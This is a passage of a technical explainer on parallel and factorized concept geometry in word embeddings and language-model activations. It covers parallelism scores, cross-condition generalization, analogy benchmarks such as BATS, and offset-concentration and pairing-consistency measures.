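# Parallel and factorized concept geometry in word embeddings and language model activations

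## Concepts as directions and how parallelism is measured

Word embeddings and language models represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one axis per number. Concept geometry is the study of how these points lie relative to one another. Its best-known observation is that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" points in roughly the same direction as "man" minus "woman". Changing female to male looks like the same step whichever pair of words one starts from, and researchers call such steps parallel. A representation is factorized when it is only the sum of separate parts, one for each variable, such as a gender part plus a royalty part.

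Factorized codes generalize well, so a rule that tells male from female among royalty will also work on commoners. But because they represent a combination as the sum of its parts, they cannot represent anything specific to the combination, such as what distinguishes a queen beyond being female and royal. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys and found that they represented the hidden rule of a task abstractly, meaning that a classifier for the rule kept working on combinations of circumstances absent from its training. The same neurons also allowed a simple readout of nearly every other way of grouping those combinations, which a purely factorized code does not permit.

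Most of the measures relevant to whether language models also combine the two properties come from that neuroscience work. They are easier to follow once the basic objects are defined.

### Vectors, layers and probes

A word embedding is a table with one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a lender. Most of today's language models are transformers, which also start from such a table. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vector at each position with those at earlier positions and adds the result to the existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for a token after a given layer is that token's activation at that layer, typically a list of several thousand numbers. By the late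 layers, the activation of the last token reflects all the preceding text. The model then scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of this activation and the candidate's own vector, called its unembedding. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. Even a cosine of 0.3 between two difference vectors would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance, provided the activations have no shared bias towards particular directions.

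An offset is the difference between two representations that differ in one concept. "King" minus "queen" is an offset for gender, and "man" minus "woman" is another.

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, it makes one flat cut through the space and gives one answer on each side. Researchers call such a classifier a probe when they train it on a network's activations. They restrict it to flat cuts because a sufficiently flexible classifier could compute a property that the network had not made easy to read. The restriction also fits a common picture of activations as weighted sums of directions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activation as f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of some feature of the text, such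 as "is written in French", and each f is that feature's value. When two directions overlap, a readout along one also picks up the other feature's value, which they call interference.

A successful probe shows only that a property can be read off the activation, which Shi and colleagues place near the bottom of a scale of claims about a feature. To show that the network uses the property, one has to change it in the activation and measure the effect on the output.

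### An example with four words

Take two variables with two values each. Let s be gender (+1 for male, −1 for female) and c be language (+1 for English, −1 for French). They give four conditions, a condition being one combination of values: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Suppose a model represented these words by the rule

z = a·s·e₁ + b·c·e₂ + g·s·c·e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a = b = 1 and g = 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the form is general enough to carry every definition below. The four points are:

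- king: (1, 1, 0.5)
- queen: (−1, 1, −0.5)
- roi: (1, −1, −0.5)
- reine: (−1, −1, 0.5)

The gender offset is king minus queen, or (2, 0, 1), in English and roi minus reine, or (2, 0, −1), in French. The offsets have the same e₁ component and opposite e₃ components. Their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. More generally, the cosine between (a, 0, g) and (a, 0, −g) is (a² − g²)/(a² + g²).

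The last term of the rule keeps the offsets from being parallel. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives the general version. Any assignment of vectors to the four combinations of two binary variables s and c, each equal to ±1, can be written in exactly one way as an overall mean, plus s times one vector, plus c times another, plus s·c times a third. The gender offset in language c is then twice the s vector plus 2c times the s·c vector, so it is the same in both languages only if the s·c vector is zero.

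That leftover vector is the interaction component, the part of a condition's representation that remains after subtracting the separate contributions of its variables. The same subtraction works when a variable has many values. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply it to words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They start from the average activation of a word in one grammatical role, then subtract the grand mean, the word's average deviation from that mean across both roles, and the role's average deviation across all words. The remainder is specific to the combination, such as "walk" used as a verb. They measure the size of each component by its share of the total squared length. In the four-word example, the squared lengths are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the interaction accounts for one ninth of the variation between the conditions. That is enough to lower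 the cosine from 1 to 0.6, so a middling cosine isn't necessarily evidence against a shared direction.

A factorized code is the case g = 0. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) also require the parts to lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, and they calculate how many fewer dimensions a factored code needs. For N variables with three states each, a code that can place every combination independently needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while a factored one needs 2N. For binary variables the counts are 2ᴺ − 1 and N, so three of them need seven dimensions without factoring and three with it.

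In the example, e₁ encodes gender, e₂ language, and e₃ their interaction. Most real neurons respond to several variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. It is linear when the response is a weighted sum of the variables, such as 0.7·s + 0.7·c, and nonlinear when the response depends on their combination, as any response containing s·c does. Only nonlinear mixing adds dimensions. Linear mixing does not disrupt the geometry. Rotating the whole arrangement can make every neuron respond to every variable, but it preserves all distances and cosines, as well as which groups of points a hyperplane can separate. A code can therefore be perfectly factorized even if no single neuron represents only one variable.

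### Four arrangements of four conditions

Bernardi and colleagues compare four ways of placing four conditions in space, and most later work returns to one or another of them.

In a random arrangement, the conditions' positions are unrelated to one another. With enough neurons, the points end up about equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear boundary can then separate any two points from the other two, so gender, language and every other such grouping can be read out. But because the positions of the English and French words are unrelated, the boundary that best separates "king" from "queen" is as likely to classify the gender of the French words wrongly as correctly.

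A clustered arrangement puts both male words at one point and both female words at another. Any boundary that separates the male and female words in English also separates them in French, but the language of each word is lost and only gender can be read.

A factorized code places "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" at the corners of a square, with gender along one side and language along the other, so that both variables are readable and transferable. One grouping still fails. No flat cut can separate "king" and "reine" from "queen" and "roi", because each pair sits at opposite corners. This grouping is called exclusive or (XOR), since membership depends on whether the two variables, each coded as 0 or 1, have the same value. A flat cut can get at most three of the four words right, by separating one corner from the rest.

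The distorted square fixes this by lifting two opposite corners above the plane and pushing the other two below it. A cut parallel to the original plane then separates the diagonals. If the distortion is moderate, the cuts for gender and language still transfer. In simulations by Bernardi and colleagues, a surprisingly wide range of distortions preserved both this transfer and the separation of the diagonals. The four-word example is a distorted square, where g is the height of the lift.

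### Decoding accuracy and cross-condition generalization

The usual test of whether an activation carries a variable is to train a probe on some examples of every condition and test it on other examples of the same conditions. A probe can score well on this test even if the conditions are arranged randomly and the variable has no common direction. The problem is worse for language models than for neurons because language model activations have thousands of dimensions. In seven or more dimensions, a hyperplane can split eight points in general position into any two groups, so with little scatter around the points, ordinary decoding will succeed almost regardless of the geometry.

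Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8, with one output for whether the digit was odd or even and another for whether it was larger than 4. A linear classifier could decode every division of the eight digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer with accuracy close to 1, including divisions unrelated to the network's two outputs. Only the odd/even and large/small classifiers also worked on digits left out of their training. The monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex showed a similar pattern just after a stimulus appeared. A classifier decoded the hidden context there with accuracy of about 0.9 but performed at chance on conditions it had not been trained on.

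Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) distinguishes the two situations. Suppose there are eight conditions, split into two groups, here of four each. Such a split is called a dichotomy. A linear classifier is trained to separate the groups using three conditions from each, then tested on the two held-out conditions. There are 16 ways to choose the held-out pair, and CCGP is the average accuracy over all of them. A variable is abstract, in the neuroscience sense, when its CCGP is significantly above what a random arrangement would give.

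Chance CCGP for two groups is 0.5, but the spread around it has to be estimated with a suitable control. Bernardi and colleagues move the centres of the eight conditions to random positions while preserving the total variance between them. They keep each condition's trial-to-trial scatter but permute its axes, then recompute CCGP, repeating the procedure many times. They treat a value as above chance when it lies above a band of two standard deviations. The scores of the other dichotomies are not a suitable control, because the dichotomies partly overlap and their scores are correlated.

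CCGP depends on how the conditions are split. In the four-word example, the natural split trains on English and tests on French, or the reverse. Another split trains on "king" against "reine" and tests on "roi" against "queen". This confounds gender with language, so the classifier's weights point along (1, 1, 0), both held-out words score zero, and accuracy is 50%. Averaging over all four possible splits would therefore lower the result even for a perfect square. Designs with eight conditions are less affected, because having three training conditions on each side lets much of the confounding cancel. This makes CCGP hard to compare across designs. The transfer figures below all use the natural split.

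### The parallelism score and shattering dimensionality

The parallelism score (PS) measures how parallel the offsets between conditions are, without training a classifier. For a dichotomy that splits eight conditions into two groups of four, each condition in one group is paired with one in the other. Subtracting one condition's mean activation from the other's in each pair, then scaling the result to length 1, gives four offsets. The score for that pairing is the mean cosine over the six pairs of offsets. The groups can be paired in 24 ways, and Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score among them, so as not to assume in advance which conditions belong together.

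The example has only two pairings. Pairing "king" with "queen" and "roi" with "reine" gives 0.6, and the crossed pairing gives 0, so the PS for gender is 0.6. When the pairing is obvious, as it is for translated words, researchers often compute the cosine for that pairing alone. This choice affects the chance level, because the expected cosine between random offsets is about zero, but the largest of 24 averages tends to be somewhat higher. Bernardi and colleagues therefore estimate chance by randomly reassigning condition labels to trials, separately for each neuron, and recomputing the score 1,000 times.

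Shattering dimensionality (SD) measures flexibility, which CCGP and PS do not. It is the ordinary decoding accuracy of a linear classifier, averaged over all balanced dichotomies. Eight conditions have 35 of these, and four conditions have three (gender, language and XOR). Chance is again 0.5, but a factorized code also scores above chance, so it is more useful to compare the SD with that of a factorized code of matching quality. Bernardi and colleagues build one by placing eight artificial conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting the lengths of its sides until the CCGP of the main variables equals the measured values. They then compute the SD of the box. If the real code's SD is well above the box's, that is evidence that the real code represents interactions between variables as well as the separate variables.

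The method needs little change for language models. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, take the activation at the token just before the model's answer, at each intermediate layer, and average over the trials in each of eight conditions, which gives eight points and the same 35 dichotomies. The source of noise is different, because a neuron fires differently each time the same picture appears, while a model computes the same activation every time for the same text. The scatter around a condition's centre therefore comes from everything else that varies between prompts, so very uniform prompts are enough to produce high decoding accuracy and a high SD.

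For the four words, let the scatter be a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. Let each classifier point along the line between the averages of its two groups, with the threshold halfway. Changing a, b and g then reproduces all four arrangements, and these are the scores for gender:

| Arrangement | a, b, g | PS | Probe, same language | Probe, other language | XOR readout | SD |
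|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (tetrahedron) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Clustered by gender | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% | 65.9% |
| Square | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% | 81.8% |
| Distorted square | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.6 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 84.1% | 93.2% |

A gender probe trained only on English is 98.7% accurate in English and 91% accurate in French, and the XOR grouping can be read out with 84% accuracy, so the representation supports both abstraction and flexible readout, though imperfectly. How much transfer accuracy is lost for a given gain in XOR accuracy depends on the starting value of g. At g = 0.25, the transferred probe is about 97% accurate and the XOR readout 69%; at g = 0.75, the figures are 76% and 93%. The loss in transfer accuracy comes from training on one language. A probe trained on both would align with e₁, ignore the interaction, and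 reach 97.7% in each.

### From the cosine to the accuracy of a transferred probe

The cosine determines transfer accuracy by a short formula. Yang and colleagues consider a probe that points along the offset u measured in one context, and they apply it in another context, where the offset is u′. Write α for the cosine between u and u′, and σ for the standard deviation of the scatter in the new context along the probe's direction. If the probe's scores are roughly bell-shaped, then

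error ≈ Φ(−α·‖u′‖ / 2σ)

where ‖u′‖ is the length of u′, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

To derive the error rate, we measure positions in the new context from the midpoint between its two groups, so the group centres sit at +u′/2 and −u′/2. Projecting the centres onto the probe puts them at ±α‖u′‖/2, and an error occurs when the scatter carries a point across zero. In the example, α is 0.6, ‖u′‖ is √5 ≈ 2.24 and σ is 0.5, so the error rate is Φ(−1.34), or about 9%, as in the table.

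At α = 0 the formula gives 50%, and a negative cosine gives accuracy below chance, as with the XOR grouping. A classifier trained for XOR on English alone becomes a gender probe, with "king" on one side and "queen" on the other. In French the grouping is reversed, with "reine" in the same group as "king". The cosine is −0.6, and the classifier is right 9% of the time on French. XOR can be decoded from this code, but it is far from abstract. Yang and colleagues prove that α = 1 is equivalent to the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all offsets for a concept point in exactly the same direction.

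But a high cosine does not guarantee a high CCGP, partly because accuracy in the formula depends on the length of the new offset as well as its direction. Shrinking the French offset of a perfect square to a fifth of its length turns the square into a trapezoid. The PS for gender stays at 1, but accuracy in French falls to about 66%.

A high PS also doesn't guarantee a high CCGP because the derivation first re-centres the new context on its own midpoint, which CCGP does not allow. Suppose language moved words along the gender direction too, so that z = s·e₁ + c·(e₁ + e₂). The four words now form a slanted parallelogram with a PS of exactly 1. A probe trained on English puts its threshold at 1 along e₁, halfway between "queen" at 0 and "king" at 2. "Roi" sits at 0, so the probe classifies nearly every instance of it as female, and accuracy in French is 51%. Subtracting the French midpoint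 first brings accuracy back to 97.7%. The original example doesn't need this correction because its language direction is perpendicular to the probe. Bernardi and colleagues therefore infer good generalization from a high parallelism score only if the directions of different variables are close to perpendicular and the scatter is not so lopsided that it tilts the classifier away from the offset.

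## Word analogies in word embeddings

Researchers looked for parallel offsets in word embeddings years before anyone computed a CCGP for a language model. They tested for them with analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" If "man" and "woman" differ by the same gender offset as "king" and "queen", adding that offset to the embedding of "king" gives the embedding of "queen".

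The idea of solving analogies with vector arithmetic is older than word embeddings. In 1973, as Chen, Peterson and Griffiths recount in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), the cognitive scientists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and relations are the differences between them. They placed animals in this space using multidimensional scaling, which turns similarity into distance. To answer "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", they looked for the animal nearest to pig − rat + goat, the point that forms a parallelogram with the other three. The model worked well for animals, but few researchers followed it up for the next four decades.

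The idea of solving analogies with vector arithmetic came back in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig tested it on word vectors from a neural network trained to predict words in 320 million words of broadcast news. The network was not trained on analogies, but "king" − "man" + "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". With their largest vectors, the same arithmetic correctly answered about 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions, choosing each answer from tens of thousands of words.

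Later that year Mikolov and other colleagues published word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. They also published 19,544 analogy questions, usually called the Google test. GloVe, a 2014 method that fits counts of how often words occur near each other, scored about 75% on this test. Neither method is trained to produce parallelograms, but *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) derives them from word co-occurrence statistics.

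### The 3CosAdd rule and its exclusions

Write the question as a : a* :: b : ?, where a is "man", a* is "woman", b is "king" and the wanted answer, b*, is "queen". The 2013 rule, now known as 3CosAdd, returns the word x that maximizes

cos(x, a* − a + b), where x may not be a, a* or b.

Excluding the three input words strongly affects the results. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google test on word2vec vectors without this exclusion. The word nearest to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so an analogy such as "king" − "man" + "woman" usually returns "king".

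When b is excluded from the candidate answers, the correct word may be chosen only because it is the next closest to b. Linzen measured this with rules that use less of the question. The full rule was right 60% of the time, compared with about 31% for choosing the word closest to a* + b, which ignores a, and about 24% for choosing the nearest neighbour of b, which ignores both a and a*. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. A noun's plural is so close to its singular that the test gives little evidence about whether a plural direction exists.

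Linzen also reversed the questions, for example asking for the base form of "screaming" instead of the participle of "scream". Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, although a consistent offset should work equally well in both directions. It fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. Some of the drop for cities is expected, because many cities share one state and their offsets cannot all be equal. This does not explain the drop for capitals, since countries and capitals match one to one. Across the relations, the change in accuracy on reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change for the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses no offset.

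The full rule still beat the simpler ones in every category, by a margin that depended on how the vectors were made. Of Linzen's three sets, the vectors trained with a window of two words on either side gave the best evidence for consistent offsets. The full rule had its lowest total score on them, 53%, but the simpler rules scored only 11% and 12%.

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) suggests that the sum lands so close to b because offsets are typically too small to move b very far. Its evidence is that accuracy falls as the target gets farther from the input words. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) disputes this explanation. The offset from a to a* should be long enough to reach b*, because it is about as long as the offset from b to b*. In word2vec, offsets are about as long as the word vectors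 themselves, and the problem is their direction.

The algebra is short. Up to a constant, the score of the right answer is

(b + a* − a)·b* = b·b* + (a* − a)·(b* − b) + (a* − a)·b

The first term measures how similar b and b* are, whatever their relation. Only the second measures whether the offsets agree, and the third does not involve b*. When Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for word2vec, the first was the largest, and the second was almost always smaller, though always positive.

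By the same algebra, if word vectors have length 1, b* scores higher than b only when the dot product of the two offsets exceeds 1 − cos(b, b*). The squared length of the offset from b to b* is 2(1 − cos(b, b*)), so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. Offsets with a cosine of 0.3 are much closer to parallel than random vectors would be, but the unrestricted rule will still return "king".

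### The Bigger Analogy Test Set

A single average over the Google test also hides large differences between relations. More than half of its questions about meaning, as opposed to grammar, concern countries and their capitals, which happen to be among the easiest. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups of ten:

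- Inflection changes the grammatical form of a word (student : students, follow : followed).
- Derivation makes a new word with a prefix or suffix (same : sameness, able : unable).
- Encyclopaedic relations are facts about the world (Athens : Greece, dog : bark).
- Lexical relations hold between meanings (sofa : couch, car : engine, up : down).

A GloVe model that scored 80.4% on the Google test scored 28.5% on BATS. A follow-up paper, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), reports GloVe accuracies of 59.9% on inflection questions, 31.5% on encyclopaedic questions, 10.9% on lexical questions and 10.2% on derivational questions. Word2vec had nearly the same pattern of scores.

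Accuracy varies just as widely within each group. Gladkova and colleagues also built vectors by compressing a table of co-occurrence counts, using three words of context on each side. Accuracy with these vectors was 77% for capitals and 71% for regular plurals, but 2% for animals and their young and zero for animals and their shelters (fox : den). It was 25% for male and female words, the relation in the king and queen example. Some errors were of the kind Linzen's controls would predict, such as completing "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes".

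Low accuracy can mean that the vectors lack the information or that a single offset is a poor way to extract it. Drozd and colleagues distinguished these cases with a method called LRCos. It trains a linear classifier to recognize the target class, such as words ending in "-ness", then picks the word with the highest product of class membership score and similarity to b. On word2vec vectors, this raised accuracy from 11.2% to 45.6% on derivation and from 61% to 87.2% on inflection. Accuracy on lexical relations rose only from 9.1% to 15.4%, probably because synonyms have no common class for a classifier to find. The vectors therefore contain much information that 3CosAdd misses. But LRCos does not need parallel offsets, since it succeeds whenever a linear boundary separates the target class from other words and the right answer is the member of that class closest to b.

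A rule that uses only the direction of the offset does badly. PairDistance, as Drozd and colleagues call it, chooses the x for which x − b is most parallel to a* − a and ignores how close x is to b. Under this rule, GloVe's score on the Google test dropped from 79.6% to 33.5%, and no group of BATS relations scored above 15%. Offsets could be fairly close to parallel and still fail this test, because the right answer's offset has to be more parallel to a* − a than the offsets of some 300,000 other words.

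### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues therefore measure the offsets directly instead of using analogy questions. Their offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all word pairs in a relation. It is the parallelism score with the pairing fixed in advance.

The OCS has a simple meaning. Scale every offset to length 1 and suppose that each is a shared part plus a remainder of its own:

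oᵢ = m·d + rᵢ

Here d is a unit vector shared by the whole relation, and the remainders rᵢ are perpendicular to d and, on average, to one another. The offsets have length 1, so the cosine between two different offsets is their dot product, m² + rᵢ·rⱼ. The second term averages to zero, so the mean cosine is m². Each offset's squared length is m² + ‖rᵢ‖² = 1, so m² is also the fraction of it that lies along d. An OCS of 0.3 therefore means that 30% of the squared length of a typical offset is common to the relation and the rest is specific to the word pair.

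This also explains why it helps to average several examples. With an OCS of 0.3, one offset has a cosine of about 0.55 with the shared direction, while the average of 50 offsets has a cosine of about 0.98 because their components outside that direction largely cancel. When Drozd and colleagues replaced the single offset in 3CosAdd with the average over a relation's other pairs, GloVe's accuracy rose from 59.9% to 68.8% on inflection and from 31.5% to 44.8% on encyclopaedic relations. However, the cosine between offsets and their mean can overstate how well the offsets align. Fournier and colleagues show that 50 offsets with no common direction still have an average cosine of 0.14 with their mean, because each offset is included in that mean.

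A high OCS does not establish that a relation such as "capital of" has a direction. If country names sit in one region of the space and city names in another, every offset from a country to a city will point roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. If one shuffles the pairs and subtracts each country from some other country's capital, the average offset before rescaling does not change, because the sum of the cities minus the sum of the countries is the same under any pairing.

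Correct pairing can affect only the remainders of the offsets. In the terms of the four-word example, a word such as "students" combines a noun with a grammatical number, and the remainder of its offset comes from the interaction component. Without interaction, all true plural offsets would be identical, while a shuffled offset would also contain the difference between two nouns, so true offsets would be much more parallel than shuffled ones.

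Fournier and colleagues test this with the pairing consistency score (PCS). They compute the cosines between all true offsets of a relation, then shuffle the end words among the start words and compute the cosines again. The PCS is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true set exceeds one from the shuffled set, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

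The table below shows results on the BATS relations for word2vec vectors trained on news text. The "inputs allowed" column gives the accuracy of 3CosAdd when a, a* and b are also allowed as answers, and "shuffled OCS" is the average cosine after permuting the end words.

| Relations | 3CosAdd | Inputs allowed | OCS | Shuffled OCS | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
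| Derivation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection does well on both OCS and PCS. Its average cosine of about 0.3 is well below 0.5, which fits 3CosAdd's collapse when it is allowed to return an input word. Derivation has a weaker shared direction but a clear pairing effect, though it does worse than encyclopaedic relations on the analogy test. Encyclopaedic relations have a higher OCS than derivation, but nearly all of it remains after the pairs are shuffled, so most of what the offsets share is the difference between two classes of words. Lexical relations have almost no common direction, and their PCS is close to chance.

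Shuffling leaves the shared part of the offset unchanged, so the fall in OCS gives a rough estimate of how much longer the remainders become. On average, the remainder's squared length is about 70% smaller with correct pairing than with shuffled pairing for the ten inflectional relations, and under 20% smaller for the ten encyclopaedic relations.

Encyclopaedic relations are also the only group whose accuracy does not drop when input words are allowed. This is likely because the exclusion rule sometimes blocks the right answer, a flaw that Rogers and colleagues noticed. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the answer is "white", which is an input, so standard 3CosAdd can never return it.

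To measure how much OCS can arise without a relation, Fournier and colleagues also paired words from mismatched categories, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. For encyclopaedic categories, these mismatched pairs had an OCS of 0.26, higher than the 0.198 of the real relations. Words drawn at random had an OCS of 0.000. The space was therefore not biased towards one direction, and the relevant baseline comes from words clustering into classes. The PCS was about 0.5 in all of these artificial sets, as expected.

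The two kinds of test can rank embeddings differently. On inflection, Numberbatch, which combines text statistics with a hand-built network of facts, got only 36% with 3CosAdd, against 68.6% for word2vec, but its PCS was higher, at 0.924 against 0.851. Fournier and colleagues also scored the embedding tables of two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2, before any layer had processed the words. BERT's PCS was 0.821 for inflection, 0.569 for encyclopaedic relations and 0.517 for lexical ones. GPT-2's was 0.651, 0.513 and 0.508, so its input vectors had practically no pairing structure for encyclopaedic or lexical relations.

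### Comparison with human judgements

Chen and colleagues tested the parallelogram as a model of how people think, which was its original purpose. They took word pairs that exemplify ten broad types of relation and asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation in one pair is to that in another. Each of 6,200 comparisons got at least ten usable ratings. In 4,350 of them, both pairs had the same narrow relation, such as agent and instrument. These comparisons had the highest average rating, 5.01, while those between different broad types averaged 2.70.

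The researchers then checked whether the cosine between two pairs' offsets predicted the rating. It did best for what they call case relations, such as soldier : gun. It failed completely for similar things (car : auto), contrasts (old : young) and non-attributes (fire : cold). The failure on similar things makes sense, because synonym pairs share a short offset whose direction hardly matters. The distance between the two offsets, which also takes length into account, did better on contrasts and non-attributes, although it still lagged behind on them.

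Order effects are harder to fix with a better embedding, because the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order but people's ratings sometimes depend on it. Ratings changed significantly with order in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. For example, "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" received an average rating of 4.76, and the reverse order received 2.36. Chen and colleagues suggest that people find a relation in the first pair (an angry person does not want to smile) and then look for it in the second.

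They also wrote triads of word pairs in which the middle pair shares a different relation with each of the others. "Nurse : patient" resembles "mother : baby" because one cares for the other, and "mother : baby" resembles "frog : tadpole" because one is the parent of the other, but "nurse : patient" does not resemble "frog : tadpole". Across twelve such triads, people gave the two good analogies an average rating of 5.4 and the bad one 3.0. Any model that gives each word pair one offset, whatever it is compared with, has trouble producing this pattern. If two offsets each lie within 30 degrees of a third, they lie within 60 degrees of each other, so their cosine is at least 0.5. Word2vec and GloVe showed no significant difference between the good and bad analogies.

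People's answers to analogy questions also fit the parallelogram poorly. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) found that choosing words similar to the third term accounted for the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and asked people to rate the human and model answers.

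In Liu and colleagues' study, similarity to the third word was again the better predictor of which answers people and models gave over the full range. But when a model's answers were rated higher than the human ones, the advantage grew with how parallel the offsets were in GloVe, not with similarity to the third word. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people find to be a good analogy, even if neither people nor models generate answers that way. The effect is reliable but small. Across individual answers, the correlation between parallelism in GloVe and human ratings was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

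### The same relations in current language models

A language model's good answers to analogies need not come from parallel activations. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four models whose activations they could read, measuring how parallel each analogy's offsets were in the residual stream at every fourth layer. In a regression, parallelism in GloVe, a static table of word vectors from 2014, predicted human ratings with a coefficient of 0.193. For the models' own activations, the coefficient was 0.094 in Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 in the other three, even though the models' answers were rated higher than people's. The relationship was weaker still when the activations came from words inside the analogy sentence. Part of the gap between GloVe and the models could come from the use of cosine similarity, which a few very large coordinates can dominate in language model activations,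 so the comparison doesn't establish that parallel structure is absent.

Networks can learn codes in which the arithmetic works. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports on models trained on short sequences of symbols. The test adds and subtracts the representations of whole sequences, for example (2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0), and checks whether the result is nearest to the representation of (2 5 7). Among all the sequences used in the test, the right one was nearest in 99.2% of cases. This result follows if a representation is a sum of one vector for each symbol in its position, because the terms for 3 in first place, 1 in second place and 0 in third place cancel. The variables of this factorized code are the symbols at each position, which a designer has made explicit, whereas nobody does this for words.

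A word's activation also carries its spelling, its grammatical form and much else, all of which adds to the remainder of an offset. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether parallelograms appear once information irrelevant to a relation is filtered out. They used the 14 relations of the Google test and Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7b. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for countries and cities, and took the activation of the word's last token.

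Feucht and colleagues filtered the activations using attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that copy information from one position to another. Earlier work had found that when a model repeats earlier text, concept heads copy a word's meaning and token heads copy its literal form. A head's weights define a matrix that picks out the information the head normally passes on. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads, multiplied each activation by the sum and repeated the arithmetic. For analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, accuracy rose from 47% on the raw activations to 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after it was shown five worked examples.

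The same procedure with token heads worked best for changes of spelling, such as code to coding. Plural nouns worked in both versions, while verb changes such as search to searches needed the token heads, possibly because that ending marks agreement and adds little meaning. Keeping only the strongest 256 of the transformations' 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. Llama-2-7b therefore has shared directions for these relations, but they lie in different parts of the activation for different relations, and the full vector obscures them.

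These figures are not comparable with the 2013 ones. Feucht and colleagues considered only the words of the relation being tested as candidates, a far smaller pool than a whole vocabulary. But they left the input words among the candidates, and wrong answers were often one of those words, as in Linzen's experiment. Opposites such as "possible" and "impossible" failed even after filtering, as the researchers expected. If a single offset meant "opposite of", adding it to "possible" would have to give "impossible", and adding it again would have to give "possible", but two additions lead back to the starting word only if the offset is zero.

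## Paired words in large language models

Analogy questions test one relation at a time, but research on large language models usually starts from a more general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known form, from 2022, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but most papers rely on the weak one, which almost nothing could refute.

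In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out what the hypothesis should mean for a single concept in a single model, and tested it on Llama-2-7b. The model is now old, but later work still starts from their definitions.

### One concept, two directions

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the next word that can change on its own. They specify a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for male-to-female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are causally separable because English and French each have a male and a female word for the same role, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't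 be changed into both French and Russian at once.

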